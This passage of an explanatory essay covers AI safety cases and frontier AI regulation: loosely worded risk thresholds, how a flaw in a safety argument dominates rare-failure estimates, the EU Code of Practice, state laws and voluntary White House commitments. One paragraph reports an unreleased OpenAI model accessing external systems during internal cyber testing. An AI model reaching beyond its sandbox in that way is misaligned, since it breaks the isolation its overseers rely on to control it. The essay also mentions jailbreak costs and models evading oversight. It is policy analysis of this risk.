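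Companies can take advantage of this by leaving out unfavourable results, choosing a friendly reviewer, or wording the main claim so loosely that no evidence could contradict it. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks before deploying a highly capable model. Two careful reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a model met that requirement. Waymo's safety case has a similarly broad aim, the absence of unreasonable risk, but the company also publishes crash counts that outsiders can compare with those of human drivers.

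For very rare failures, the largest risk may be a mistake in the safety argument itself. Suppose a safety case concludes that a model gives dangerous help once in a billion requests. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the true rate would then be one in 10,000, the expected rate is about one in a million. That is 1,000 times the safety case's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. An independent critic who found the mistake would therefore change the estimate far more than more precise evidence for the one-in-a-billion figure, which would hardly affect it.

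According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI then tightened the isolation of its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. A safety case that assumed the isolation would hold would have been wrong, even if it included a careful estimate of how often the model gives bad answers. Safety cases therefore need updating after incidents, and a good one states in advance which observations would show that it had failed.

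### What the rules now demand

Most current rules concern what companies must document and who must check it. OpenAI (2026) says its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how its practices fit two of these rules, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

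Companies that sign the EU Code, published in July 2025, define their own measurable criteria for acceptable risk rather than meeting a common failure rate. A company can do less testing if it shows that a new model is at least as safe as a reference model already considered safe, but the Code doesn't generally require companies to compare a new model with the previous version before release. In the United States, the standards agency NIST publishes guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, including how to report uncertainty. NIST isn't a regulator, so developers don't have to follow this guidance.

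California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. ARI, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It also accuses each of the three leading developers of abandoning or working around its own safety commitments in the previous two years. If that is right, a company's self-imposed limit gives only partial assurance, because the company can change it when a model fails to meet it.

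Governments can also hold back a model without setting a numerical standard. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Working without a fixed standard lets officials respond to dangers that no test covers. But companies can't know in advance what evidence would satisfy officials, and the public can't tell whether officials treat companies alike.

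Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The commitments are voluntary. Internal controls are usually procedures, such as who must approve a release, so the new standards may not include any limit on failures.

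Auditors will also need some agreement on what to measure. GovAI finds no accepted way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable. OpenAI supports two related California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. FAR.AI suggests governments could start by requiring its Minimal Standard for the models they buy and using it to decide which models need closer testing.

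None of these rules appears to require a company to show that a new version is no worse than the one it replaces. Such a requirement would stop some regressions that companies now report and release anyway, but it couldn't replace a minimum standard for all companies, because a company whose last model was easy to jailbreak could pass with another that was just as weak. Grok 4.5 might well have passed a rule based only on comparison because of its improvement in biology, although it was the cheapest to jailbreak of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard.
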